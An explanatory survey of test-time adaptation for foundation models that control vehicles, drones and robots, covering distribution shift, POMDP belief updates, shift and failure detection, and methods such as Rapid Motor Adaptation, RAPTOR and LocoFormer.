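# Test-time adaptation of foundation models in vehicles, drones and robots

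## What test-time adaptation is

Test-time adaptation means changing a trained model's behaviour while it is in use, without full retraining and usually without labels, the correct answers that ordinary training depends on. It matters most for machines that move, such as vehicles, drones and robots, because they encounter conditions their training data didn't cover and have to keep acting when they do.

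A delivery robot might carry parcels across a hospital site, driving along a dry corridor in the afternoon and crossing a courtyard after rain at dusk. Its software hasn't changed, but in the courtyard the camera images are darker and full of reflections, the wheels grip less well, and braking takes longer.

### The model and the shift

A foundation model controls this robot: a large model that its developers pretrained on broad data and that then serves many tasks. A foundation model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions is a vision-language-action model, or VLA. The rule that picks the agent's next action from what it has observed is its policy, and in a VLA the policy is the neural network itself. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *VANE*, write the policy of one such model as

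Â = π_Θ(o, ℓ; p)

where o is the current camera image, ℓ the instruction, Θ the network's stored weights and p a latent prompt, a few learned input vectors that steer an otherwise frozen model. The output Â is a chunk of 16 successive actions, each made of seven numbers. A change in anything on the right-hand side can change what the robot does, so there is more than one way to adapt it.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The dusk in the courtyard is a shift in appearance, because the scene looks different but the right way to drive through it may be the same. *Juno* (2026) reports that a VLA on a real robot arm succeeded in 55% of trials under changing light and 40% under artificial image noise. After adaptation to each condition, the success rates were 70% and 65% respectively.

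The wet paving is a shift in dynamics, meaning that the same action has a different effect. Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues studied such shifts on walking robots in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies* (2026) by making the floor slippery, roughening the terrain and strapping weights to the torso or a leg. When they raised the severity of simulated rocky ground from 7.5 to 10 centimetres, an unadapted policy's average return (total reward per episode) fell from 14.0 to 7.0. They had deliberately trained that policy only on flat ground, so it was probably less robust than a controller prepared for outdoor use. Wear and assembly errors have similar effects. In *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026), an arm with slightly shifted joints misses the ring it has to grasp.

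Tasks and users also change. The hospital may add a kind of parcel that the robot has never handled, or a ward may want deliveries left at a different door. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), an agent learns what the user wants over time. The person and agent finish a task together, and the agent is updated using the record of that session before it takes on the next task.

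The statistical terms for shift come from prediction and only partly fit robots. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs x while the relation between input and correct answer, p(y | x), stays the same. Label shift is a change in how often each answer y occurs while p(x | y) stays the same. Dusk is close to a covariate shift. A wet floor that looks dry is neither kind of shift, because the same image now calls for earlier braking. This means p(y | x) has changed, and making the camera image easier to interpret would not help.

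### What the sensors leave out

No sensor on the robot measures the grip of the floor ahead. This is partial observability, the condition of an agent whose sensors do not reveal everything that its best action depends on. The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot in an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. A POMDP has six elements:

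- the states S, which hold everything relevant about the world, such as the robot's position and the friction under its wheels;
- the actions A;
- the transitions T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- the reward R(s, a), the immediate payoff to expect from an action, whose discounted sum over time the agent tries to make as large as possible;
- the observations Ω that the sensors can deliver;
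- the observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o once action a has led to s′.

Since the agent cannot read off the state, it keeps a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden facts given everything observed so far. After each action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief. The factor O then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

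Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot west, but the robot stays where it is if a wall blocks it. The robot is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. After one move east, the probabilities are 0.067 for cell 1, 0.300 for cell 2, 0.333 for the goal and 0.300 for cell 4. The robot does not observe the goal, so the goal's probability becomes zero and the others are rescaled to 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If the robot moves east again and still does not observe the goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736. The belief combines both observations with the robot's moves, so it narrows down the robot's position even though each observation seems uninformative alone. In the courtyard, a wheel that slips under gentle braking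 shifts the belief towards "wet" in the same way.

The calculation assumes that T and O are known and correct. A VLA has no such tables, and a shift in dynamics is a change in T. A wet floor may therefore count as either a hidden fact to infer or a shift to learn from, depending on what the training covered.

### Why retraining often comes too late

Engineers could collect data in the courtyard, retrain the model and send the robot out again, but only if they knew about the courtyard beforehand. They can instead train in simulation under randomly varied friction, loads and terrain, a technique called domain randomisation. Alfarra and colleagues point out that this covers only the variations that somebody thought of and could simulate well, and only the combinations of them for which there was enough data. The University of Waterloo thesis *Learning at Test Time* studies this situation, in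 which the information needed for reliable behaviour appears only at deployment.

Labels are also missing. A label here would be the right motor command for each moment, and nobody is in the courtyard to supply it. Adaptation can still work because unlabelled inputs carry information about the conditions that produced them. *Adapting on the fly to test time distribution shift* (Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a handwritten character that could be a 2 with a loop or an "a". If the same writer's other 2s have no loops, the character is more likely an "a", and a model can infer this without any corrections from the writer.

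*Adaptive and Resource-efficient Agentic AI Systems for Mobile and Embedded Devices* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable networks, with varying delay and bandwidth, among the basic conditions for such devices, so a robot cannot rely on a data centre to retrain its model. Retraining on board is also difficult, because it takes a lot of computation, memory and energy. The paper compares CLIP, a foundation model for images and text, with the older image classifier VGG-19. CLIP is more accurate on a standard test (84.37% against 72.37%), but it needs 18.2 times the computation, 74 times the peak memory and 25.6 times the energy. While the robot continues to perform tasks such as braking, training adds a backward pass through the network and requires keeping gradients and other intermediate results in memory.

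Some machines can pause to adapt. The gains in *Juno* came from offline adaptation. The arm first made 40 attempts in each new condition, the adaptation then ran separately, and the adapted policy stayed frozen during the evaluation. This procedure suits an arm on a workbench better than a vehicle in traffic.

### A narrow and a broad sense of the term

In the narrow sense, test-time adaptation updates a model's parameters on unlabelled test data, and it does so by gradient steps. A loss is a number that is high when the model does badly, and its gradient gives, for every parameter, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that parameter changed a little. A gradient step moves all parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

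θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size. Without labels, L has to be a proxy objective, a loss that the system can compute from unlabelled data and minimises in the hope that the task improves too.

This parameter-updating form is often called test-time training. Niu and colleagues reserve that name for methods that add a self-supervised task to the original training. They use "fully test-time adaptation" for methods that start from an off-the-shelf model, such as Tent, which updates the model to make its predictions more confident. Robotics papers mostly ignore the distinction.

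The broad sense is that of Liu and colleagues. They define test-time adaptation as updating a model during inference without full retraining and often without labelled data, and they name autonomous vehicles, drones and service robots as the platforms that need it. Their survey sorts the methods into these families:

| Family | What changes | Do stored weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt learning | Wording, examples or reasoning steps in the input, or learned input vectors | No, the model stays frozen |
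| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small set of added or selected parameters | Yes, a small part |
| Memory augmentation | Records of recent inputs, past episodes or general facts | Rarely |
| Interactive learning | Behaviour, in response to people, demonstrations or the environment | In some methods |
| System-level techniques | The placement and timing of memory and computation | No, but they make updates affordable |

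The best-known fine-tuning method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, A and B. The layer then uses W₀ + αAB, where α is a scaling factor. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have rank 8, the number of trainable parameters drops from about 16.8 million to about 66,000.

The classification is useful, but it is loose about what counts as test-time adaptation. Liu and colleagues describe the field as the online adaptation of weights, yet they begin with prompt methods, which leave the weights unchanged. They also list techniques that developers normally apply before release, such as the reinforcement learning from human feedback used to train InstructGPT. Niu and colleagues use a narrower definition, in which a system learns at test time only if feedback from deployment changes some state (parameters, a prompt, an external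 memory) and the running system then uses the result. Collecting data for a later offline training run does not qualify, which puts the procedure in *Juno* at the edge of the category or outside it.

### Three routes to a change in behaviour

Test-time adaptation can change a model's internal state, its context or its stored parameters. The location of the change determines how long it lasts and how easily an engineer can undo it, so this is the main practical distinction for people who build or evaluate systems.

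Internal state consists of the numbers a network computes as it runs and carries from one moment to the next. Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for legged robots, uses internal state to adapt. Its policy receives a compact estimate of the current conditions, which another part of the network infers from recent experience. When Alfarra and colleagues switched that estimate off, the robot did worse under distribution shift. Niu and colleagues exclude ordinary hidden states and caches from test-time learning because these change in any run, and Liu and colleagues discuss caches under efficient inference. The exclusion is awkward for robots, because a policy that brakes earlier after three slips has adapted even if only its internal state changed.

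Context is the input a model receives beyond the current observation, such as instructions, demonstrations or a record of earlier attempts. In-context adaptation is a change in behaviour that comes from this context while the weights stay fixed. The arm that missed the ring uses the recording of its failed attempt as context for the next one. *Learning at Test Time* gives the example of a software agent that explores unfamiliar websites before its task and compiles a description of how they respond. This raised success from 2% to 23% on one set of tasks that span several sites.

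Stored parameters are the weights and other learned numbers that remain when a run ends. *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates them by fine-tuning the policy during use with rewards derived from the environment. Alfarra and colleagues also updated stored parameters. They fixed weight plates to two legs of a real four-legged robot and let it update its policy on board for four minutes. Its score for following speed commands rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150. Such parameter changes, including any mistakes, remain until somebody resets them.

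Some methods fall between these routes. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) keeps all network weights frozen and uses gradient steps to adjust only a "belief latent", a vector that conditions the policy. The loss is the squared error between the outcomes a dynamics model predicts from this vector and the actual outcomes of the robot's actions. The vector serves as a belief, but the system obtains it by training. Fast weights are also an intermediate case, because they are a small set of weights that the system rewrites during each run and uses as memory.

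### An agent produces its own data

Researchers developed most of the theory and many of the methods around image classifiers, which label a stream of pictures. Zhang's argument about handwriting depends on having several different samples from the new condition. A robot gets thousands of observations, but consecutive ones are nearly identical. In ten seconds in front of a wet wall, it can learn a good deal about that wall but little about the courtyard. Alfarra and colleagues attribute the failure of standard methods such as Tent on their walking robots to this correlation in time, along with abrupt shifts and limited computing power.

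The other difference is that the agent's actions help determine what it observes next. An image classifier receives the same next picture whether or not it labels the current one correctly, so a bad update may spoil its later answers but cannot change the data. In a robot, an update changes the parameters that determine its actions, which in turn affect the observations used for later updates. Ji and colleagues call this closed-loop coupling.

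Suppose an update makes the delivery robot crawl. The robot now hardly slips, so it predicts its own motion accurately, and a proxy objective based on those predictions improves. But the parcels arrive late, and the robot has learned nothing about braking on wet stone. Similarly, an update that steers the robot towards a glass door would fill the next batch of data with reflections. In both cases, the robot collects the data that could reveal the mistake while acting on that mistake.

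The same coupling can also help. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that every action in a POMDP both changes the world and yields information. An agent may therefore choose an action largely for what it will reveal. Braking briefly and gently at the edge of the courtyard delays the robot by a second, but the robot learns more about the paving than it would from a hundred more camera images.

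## Deciding whether a deployed agent needs to adapt

If the delivery robot slides past its stopping point in the courtyard, the cause may be a degraded camera image, relevant information the robot can't observe, a change in dynamics, or a task that is new to the robot. These causes call for different responses, and updating the model is often a poor first step. For example, if a raindrop on the lens blurs the image, a wiper fixes the problem faster than training on blurred images.

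| Cause | Typical sign | First remedy | When to change the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded input | Images look wrong, but the robot moves as commanded | Clean the lens, add light, use another sensor, slow down | The problem lasts and no other sensor gets round it |
| Hidden fact | Several explanations fit the same observations | Look again, or try a small action that would tell them apart | Training never taught the policy to use such evidence |
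| Changed dynamics | Images look normal, but motions differ from commands | Slow down and keep larger margins | The difference lasts and the robot can measure it |
| New task | Sensing and motion are normal, but the robot makes no progress | Ask for instructions, or hand over to a person | Somebody can supply examples or a reward |

The signs can overlap. For example, rain at dusk degrades both the image and the grip. Slowing down is a sensible default for a ground robot because it leaves more time for the other remedies. A drone has to keep flying and a car in fast traffic can't simply stop, so their designers need to choose a safe holding behaviour in advance.

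In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for the same order of work in foundation models generally. Their system first diagnoses the kind of shift, then selects a response, such as updating the model, retrieving information, using a tool, abstaining or escalating to a person. It checks the result and diagnoses the shift again if the check fails. They acknowledge that the full loop is slow and propose running it only on inputs that the diagnosis flags.

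### Uncertainty about the environment itself

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent with limited training faces partial observability even when its sensors reveal everything. In the paper's example, a robot zookeeper must find the otters in a zoo it has never visited. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map. Training favours the map because the robot learns to interpret every map in the training zoos perfectly. In a new zoo, it may misinterpret the map, and peeking is better if that happens more than 5% of the time. The map gives the otters' location, but the robot is uncertain how to interpret it.

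Ghosh and colleagues call the resulting problem an epistemic POMDP. Let D be the evidence from training and P(M | D) the probability, given that evidence, that M is the true environment. Each episode begins with a random draw of one M from this distribution. M then stays fixed, and the agent observes the ordinary state s but not M. The full state is therefore the pair (M, s), even if s contains everything a camera could show. The expected return of a policy π at test time is its average over the candidates:

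J(π) = E[ return of π in M ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The equality holds if the true environment comes from the assumed prior distribution. The best policy therefore generally depends on the history of the episode, because earlier outcomes reveal something about M. The best action may even be optimal in none of the candidate environments. Peeking is an example, since a robot that knew how to interpret the map would not need to peek.

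Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess the label of a clothing photograph until it was right, losing one point for each wrong guess. A standard learning algorithm produced a policy that repeated the same wrong guess indefinitely. Suppose training leaves an 80% probability that the picture shows a boot and a 20% probability that it shows a trainer. An agent that always guesses "boot" will never finish in one case out of five. Guessing "boot" and then "trainer" averages 0.2 wrong guesses. The best policy without memory of earlier guesses picks each label at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the label's likelihood, and averages 0.8 wrong guesses.

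Better training can also prepare a policy for this uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of 200 levels from each of four video games, then combined them. The combined policy scored higher than a standard method on new levels in three games and equalled it in the fourth. It has no memory of the episode, so it achieved these gains without adapting during use.

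### Narrowing down a hidden fact

An agent that knows the candidate explanations may need only a belief update. Consider a drone that gives even odds that it is carrying a payload. A slow climb is four times likelier with a payload than without one. After one slow climb, the probability of a payload is

(4 × 0.5) ÷ (4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.80

A second, independent slow climb raises the odds that the drone is carrying a load from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of 0.94. The drone can then switch to its settings for loaded flight without changing any model weights. A policy that infers hidden facts from its recent history has learned to do a version of this calculation.

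If the same headwind slowed both climbs, they are not independent, so the second adds almost nothing and the probability should stay near 0.80. The probability also depends on which explanations are considered. Suppose a weak battery makes a slow climb as likely as a payload does, and all three conditions (payload, weak battery, neither) start out equally probable. After two slow climbs, payload and weak battery each have a probability of 16/33, or 0.48. More climbs cannot distinguish between them, but a voltage reading could.

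### Detecting a shift without labels

The system has to detect a problem before it can diagnose it. One approach is to measure how unusual an input is to the model. A neural network turns each input into internal vectors called features, which a detector can compare with features stored from earlier runs. For example, the detector can compute the Mahalanobis distance, which is the new vector's distance from the average stored vector, scaled by how much the stored vectors vary in each direction.

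But an unfamiliar input doesn't always lead to failure. *SAFE* (2025) objects to detectors that treat any departure from past successes as a failure, since VLAs are supposed to handle new tasks. It compares methods by the probability that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one, where 50% is chance. Averaged over several VLAs and simulators, the Mahalanobis distance scored 80.3% on familiar tasks and 67.5% on new ones. Measures based on the model's uncertainty about its output tokens scored only 48% to 62%.

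Detectors that compare features with the training data can also miss failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes real robot failures during which the features stayed close to the training data. It adds a second detector, which checks whether successive plans agree where they overlap. This catches some of the missed failures, but it can raise the alarm late, and some failures trigger neither detector.

One unusual reading is weak evidence of a shift, so sequential tests accumulate evidence over many readings. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) applies such a test to prediction entropy, which is low when a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one answer and high when it spreads the probability out. The method first collects the original model's entropies on familiar data. During use, it converts each new entropy into u, its rank among those entropies, scaled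 to between 0 and 1. If nothing has shifted, all values of u are equally likely.

The test then works like a gambler betting toy money against the claim that nothing has shifted. The gambler starts with one unit, and each reading multiplies the wealth by b(u), a number between 0 and 2 that averages 1 when there is no shift:

M_t = b(u₁) × b(u₂) × … × b(u_t)

Without a shift, the expected wealth after the next reading equals the current wealth. A process with this property is a martingale, and *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (2022) explains that it seldom grows very large, which limits false alarms. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) raises the alarm when wealth reaches 1/α, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm to at most α. For α = 0.01, the threshold is 100. If every reading falls at the 90th percentile, the bet b(u) = 0.5 +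 u multiplies the wealth by 1.4 each time, and the wealth passes 100 at the 14th reading.

Robots can easily break the conditions for this guarantee. The new readings must be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Fourteen nearly identical frames of one glossy wall could trigger the alarm although the robot has seen only one unusual thing. A small reference sample also biases the ranks slightly. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* points out that a gambler who bets on that bias accumulates winnings even without a shift. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting the payoff expected without a shift.

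Even a valid alarm shows only that the entropies have changed. A wet floor that looks dry does not change them, so this test would miss the shift that made the robot slide.

### Detecting a coming failure

Failure detectors for VLAs instead predict whether a run will fail. They need no labels during use, but training them requires runs labeled as successes or failures. The detector in *SAFE* passes features from the VLA's final layer to a very small network, which outputs a failure score at each step. Conformal prediction then uses the scores of successful runs to set an alarm threshold, so that a new successful run stays below it throughout with probability 1 − α. This limits false alarms on tasks like those used for calibration, but does not limit missed failures. On new tasks, the better of two versions gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one 78.0% of the time.

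Training a failure detector on whole runs marks every step of a failed run as failure, including the early steps of a robot that did nothing wrong until it dropped a pot halfway through. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) uses whole-run labels to train a detector to identify which actions signal the failure. The detector was 13.1% more accurate than a monitor built on a vision-language model and more than 2,000 times faster.

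In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) train their detector on each failed run only up to the moment the failure becomes apparent, so that it learns to recognise what comes before. They score detectors by how many failures each catches in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. On skills absent from training, their detector scored 39.0 out of 100 and the SAFE detector scored 30.1. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance scored 15.9, down from 71.2 on familiar tasks.

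They also bound false alarms and late or missed detections together, and their procedure sets no threshold when the data can't support both targets. That happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs, depending on the target. When it did set a threshold, both bounds held every time on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false-alarm bound held in 40% to 86% of those runs and the detection bound in 57% to 90%. A common alternative that bounds only false alarms met its target in at most 21% of runs on new tasks.

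A detector's actual false alarm rate can be well above its design target. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set several detectors to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs, then tested them on other simulated runs. A simple monitor that counts how long the arm has gone without noticeable movement gave 7.25% false alarms and missed 12.1% of failures with one VLA. With another VLA, it gave 7.04% false alarms and missed 48.1% of failures. A detector modelled on SAFE gave 26.5% false alarms.

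The probability that an alarm is justified also depends on how often the robot fails. The first VLA failed in 13.7% of runs, so Bayes' rule gives a 66% probability that an alarm from the simple monitor was justified. For the second VLA, which failed in 11.4% of runs, the probability was 49%.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

A correct alarm may still come too late to be useful. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saved the simulator's state throughout each run and restarted from those points 128,340 times. By a cautious estimate, 14 of the 66 failed runs had a point from which carrying on would succeed at least half the time. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, lets go if necessary and retreats, raised the number to 34. The other 32 runs had no such point under either response.

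They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it answers every alarm by resetting and starting again. The break-even rate, as a share of successful runs, is

f* = p ÷ (1 − p) × d c (T − t) ÷ (Δ + C)

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, c is the cost of one step, and T − t is the average number of steps an alarm saves in a failed run. The direct cost of a needless reset is Δ, and the expected cost of completing a task without intervention is C. For the first VLA, the simple monitor saved 87 of 220 steps per detected failure, which gives a break-even rate of 1.01%, far below the actual rate of 7.25%. Even a detector that flagged every failure at the first step would have a break-even rate of only about 3%.

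These figures would be too strict for a vehicle. Every failure in the simulations was a timeout, so stopping early saved only time, whereas in traffic it might prevent a collision. Changing the response from a reset to the scripted recovery cut the extra cost by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4, but no detector was clearly better than never intervening on the two strongest test conditions. The SAFE-style detector did save money with a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs.

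A robot can choose a better response if the alarm indicates what kind of failure is coming. The detector of Podolinsky and colleagues also predicts the failure type, such as a bad grasp or a lack of progress. They suggest preparing for the riskiest of the three most likely types with a stop, a retry or a handover to a person. If the alarm is false, an automatic weight update could spoil a working policy, which is one reason to test proposed updates before using them.

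### The case for broader training

Adaptation matters less if training already covers enough of the world. In September 2026 the robot maker Figure presented evidence for this with Helix 2.5, a model for its humanoid robots. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and that its robots were working there without any new training. By Figure's own count, which the Chinese outlet 爱范儿 reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A policy with the same hardware and task data, but without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%.

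Under the rules reported in 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, each task used one fixed version of the model, a partly finished task earned nothing, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. The robots had already learned the three tasks (tidying toys, making a bed and folding towels) from data collected elsewhere, but the homes and objects were new to them. Some in the industry reject the broader conclusion, and 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports the view that the model doesn't generalise at all.

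If Figure's numbers are right, pretraining can replace much of the data collection that a new site used to require. The results don't show that adaptation is unnecessary, because 183 of the 420 trials failed and the published comparison doesn't include a robot that adapted in the same homes. The trials also varied rooms and objects, so they are weak evidence about how well a robot copes with worn joints or slippery floors.

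### Inputs that no update can handle

Wang and colleagues argue from the other direction that some inputs lie beyond both training and adaptation. They define the set of inputs that a model can reach by changing its parameters:

R(Θ) = { x : some θ′ in Θ has expected loss of at most ε on x }

Θ contains every parameter setting that practical adjustment could produce, and ε is the tolerated error. They call the boundary of this set the parameter coverage ceiling. They place inputs beyond this ceiling if the inputs need information found neither in the model nor in the data available at deployment, or more exact computation than any feasible setting could deliver.

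Wang and colleagues promise a proof in the abstract, but the body only sketches an argument and doesn't define "feasible" precisely. Most of the argument depends on that word. Some setting of the weights would produce the right answer for almost any single fact, so the question is whether the available data could lead to that setting. They acknowledge that their companion result, that outside resources extend the feasible set, is true by definition. Their case about computation is weaker because it relies partly on experiments from 2023 with much less capable models.

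The argument about information holds for robots, within limits. If the hospital changes a door code overnight, no amount of training on camera images will reveal the new one, and the robot has to ask. A larger model doesn't help either, which is part of Wang and colleagues' reply to the objection that scaling will solve the problem. On wet paving, however, the robot can get the missing information from its own slipping. The limit on its performance therefore depends on what it can observe and try out as well as on its parameters.

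### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Even below that ceiling, unlabelled data can't guarantee that an update will help. Suppose the robot starts braking 4 metres before each stop and meets dark, shiny paving. It should brake at 6 metres if the paving is wet, but at 3 metres if the hospital has laid polished stone with excellent grip. The images are identical, so a method that learns only from images makes the same update in both cases. Braking earlier helps on the wet paving but hurts on the polished stone, and braking slightly later does the reverse, so no update improves both, however many images the robot collects.

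In general, unlabelled inputs provide information about p(x), but good behaviour depends on p(y | x), so guaranteeing that adaptation will help requires an assumption that connects the two. Zhang's handwriting example assumes that a writer forms the same character consistently. Methods that make predictions more confident assume that the model's favoured answers are mostly right. When those answers are wrong, the update reinforces the error. Under some shifts, the confidence objective and task accuracy can improve together, so Wang and colleagues' description of such an objective as a proxy decoupled from task accuracy is too strong as a general claim. However, the loss alone can't show whether the current shift is one of those.

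A robot can sometimes take a measurement instead of relying on an assumption. For example, it could distinguish water from polished stone by gently testing its brakes, though this wouldn't help it detect that ward staff now want parcels left at a different door.

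## Adapting through the history of the current run

A policy can learn by itself to use such measurements if it trains in enough different environments. In each training episode, the simulator draws a set of hidden facts c, such as the friction of the floor or the weight of the load. The policy sees only the history H_t, its observations and actions so far. A network with memory can earn more reward than one without, for example by braking earlier after a slip. Training therefore favours weights that carry forward information from the history that distinguishes one floor from another.

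The network's internal state then approximates the belief P(c | H_t). During use, only this state changes, not the stored weights.

### Rapid motor adaptation

Rapid Motor Adaptation (*RMA*), a method for legged robots, has two training phases. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) ran both in simulation, then put the result on a real 12-kilogram four-legged robot.

In the first phase, the policy receives privileged information, meaning facts that a simulator has but a real robot can't measure. These are 17 numbers, e_t, which give the load's mass and position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction and the local height of the terrain. An encoder network μ compresses them into eight numbers, z_t. The policy π combines these with the robot's current state x_t and its previous action to choose the next joint positions:

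z_t = μ(e_t)

a_t = π(x_t, a_{t−1}, z_t)

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network by trial and error to raise its reward, trains μ and π together. As a result, z_t captures physical conditions only insofar as they affect how the robot should change its behaviour.

The real robot has no access to e_t, so in the second phase another network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z_t from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. It can do this because a joint that receives the same command moves differently under a heavy load or on ice. The simulator still has the true z_t, so training minimises the squared error of the estimate. While collecting data for this phase, Kumar and colleagues had the policy control the simulated robot using the module's own estimates, including the very poor ones at the start. If the policy had used the true values, the module would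 have trained only on smooth walking and wouldn't have learned to cope with the stumbles that its own errors cause. On the real robot, the module updates its estimate 10 times a second, and the policy acts 100 times a second using the latest estimate.

A network trained to minimise squared error learns to approximate the mean of the belief, so its estimate leaves out the spread. If data from half a second of walking fits dry and wet concrete equally well, the network outputs a value in between. The policy then acts just as it would if the floor were certain to be moderately slippery.

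In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training conditions, the policy succeeded in 73.5% of runs with the module, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% with the true z_t. The module closed 89% of the gap between the last two. A version that estimated the 17 physical numbers directly succeeded in only 56.5% of runs. Kumar and colleagues conclude that estimating these numbers exactly is difficult and unnecessary. Different combinations of load and motor strength can produce the same movements, and the policy only needs to choose the right action.

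The real robot adapted in less than a second and crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. It carried loads of up to 12 kilograms, although the training loads had gone up to only 6. Each load test had only five trials. The robot succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail and in 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. It had no camera, and it sometimes failed when it dropped suddenly on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs.

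Half a second of history is enough for a walking robot because every step provides new evidence about the ground. With the same half-second window, a delivery robot that coasts for a second after a slip would no longer have the slip in its history.

### More bodies and longer memories

A recurrent network updates a hidden state at every step and passes it on to the next, so it has no fixed window. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) used a recurrent network to fly many kinds of quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The paper calls the network a foundation policy because it covers so many aircraft, but it has only 2,084 parameters and 16 numbers in its hidden state.

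They first sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors with different masses, sizes, thrust curves and motor delays, and trained a separate teacher policy for each. Each teacher flew only its own drone and observed everything about it, including the motor speeds and outside forces. A single student then flew all 1,000 drones and learned to match the motor commands each drone's teacher would have given. The student wasn't told which drone it was flying, so it had to infer this from the effects of its commands. For example, if doubling the motor command quadruples the acceleration, the drone's thrust curve bends upwards. An earlier attempt to train one recurrent policy directly by reinforcement learning had shown no sign of converging.

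To find out what the hidden state contained, Eschmann and colleagues fitted a linear formula that predicts a drone's thrust-to-weight ratio from it. On held-out data, the formula explained 95% of the variation in this ratio, even though they had never trained the network to predict it.

The policy flew 10 real quadrotors, from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms, and two more in other simulators. Eschmann and colleagues report that it adapts within milliseconds. In one test, a pilot accelerated a drone to 4.5 metres per second, then switched on the policy with its hidden state reset, and the policy brought the drone under control. On one small drone, the policy's typical error on a fast figure-eight path was 0.19 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for a policy trained only for that drone.

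Some drones, which took their velocity readings directly from a motion-capture system, slowly bobbed up and down. Eschmann and colleagues reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying those readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds. A simulated drone with a thrust-to-weight ratio of about 12 stayed stable under the policy, but with a large altitude error. Training had only covered ratios up to 5, and when the researchers limited the drone's ratio to 5, it tracked its path very well.

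*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the policy's memory across falls. The policy, a transformer that can look back at earlier steps, was trained on about 100,000 simulated robots with two or four legs, some of them with wheels. Their masses, control gains and joint limits varied widely. One training episode could contain several attempts with the same robot, and training maximised the total reward over all of them. In the next attempt, the policy can therefore use what a fall revealed about how the body responds. With six layers and segments of 128 steps, such a network can use up to 896 steps of history, or about 18 seconds.

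LocoFormer scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, averaged over 10 simulated robot models that it had not trained on. Five seconds of practice raised this to 0.98, close to the 0.99 of policies trained on each specific robot. A longer history helped more than a description of the body in this test, as a transformer that received the robot's exact build but had only 64 steps of memory scored 0.78.

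A recurrent network trained the same way as LocoFormer scored only 0.37, which Liu, Pathak and Agarwal attribute to its architecture. But a much smaller recurrent network did adapt in RAPTOR after learning from teachers, which suggests that the training method may matter too.

In the real world, LocoFormer controlled four robot models. When the researchers locked one knee of a walking four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. After they cut off its lower legs, it stepped in place for 7 to 8 seconds, then moved forwards with large swings of its thighs, although a caption in the same paper gives tens of seconds. A two-legged configuration without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. The paper reports no success rates for these demonstrations. Training took 500 times as much computation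 as training a policy for a single robot.

### A belief estimator for behavioural foundation models

RAPTOR and LocoFormer each cover one kind of task. A behavioural foundation model learns from records of behaviour that contain no rewards, and can then pursue a goal specified as a reward without further training. In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) found that a leading type of these models fails when the records come from environments that work differently from one another. The model forecasts which states a policy will lead to. If the left door is open in some recorded mazes and the right door in others, it averages the two forecasts and chooses a compromise that suits neither.

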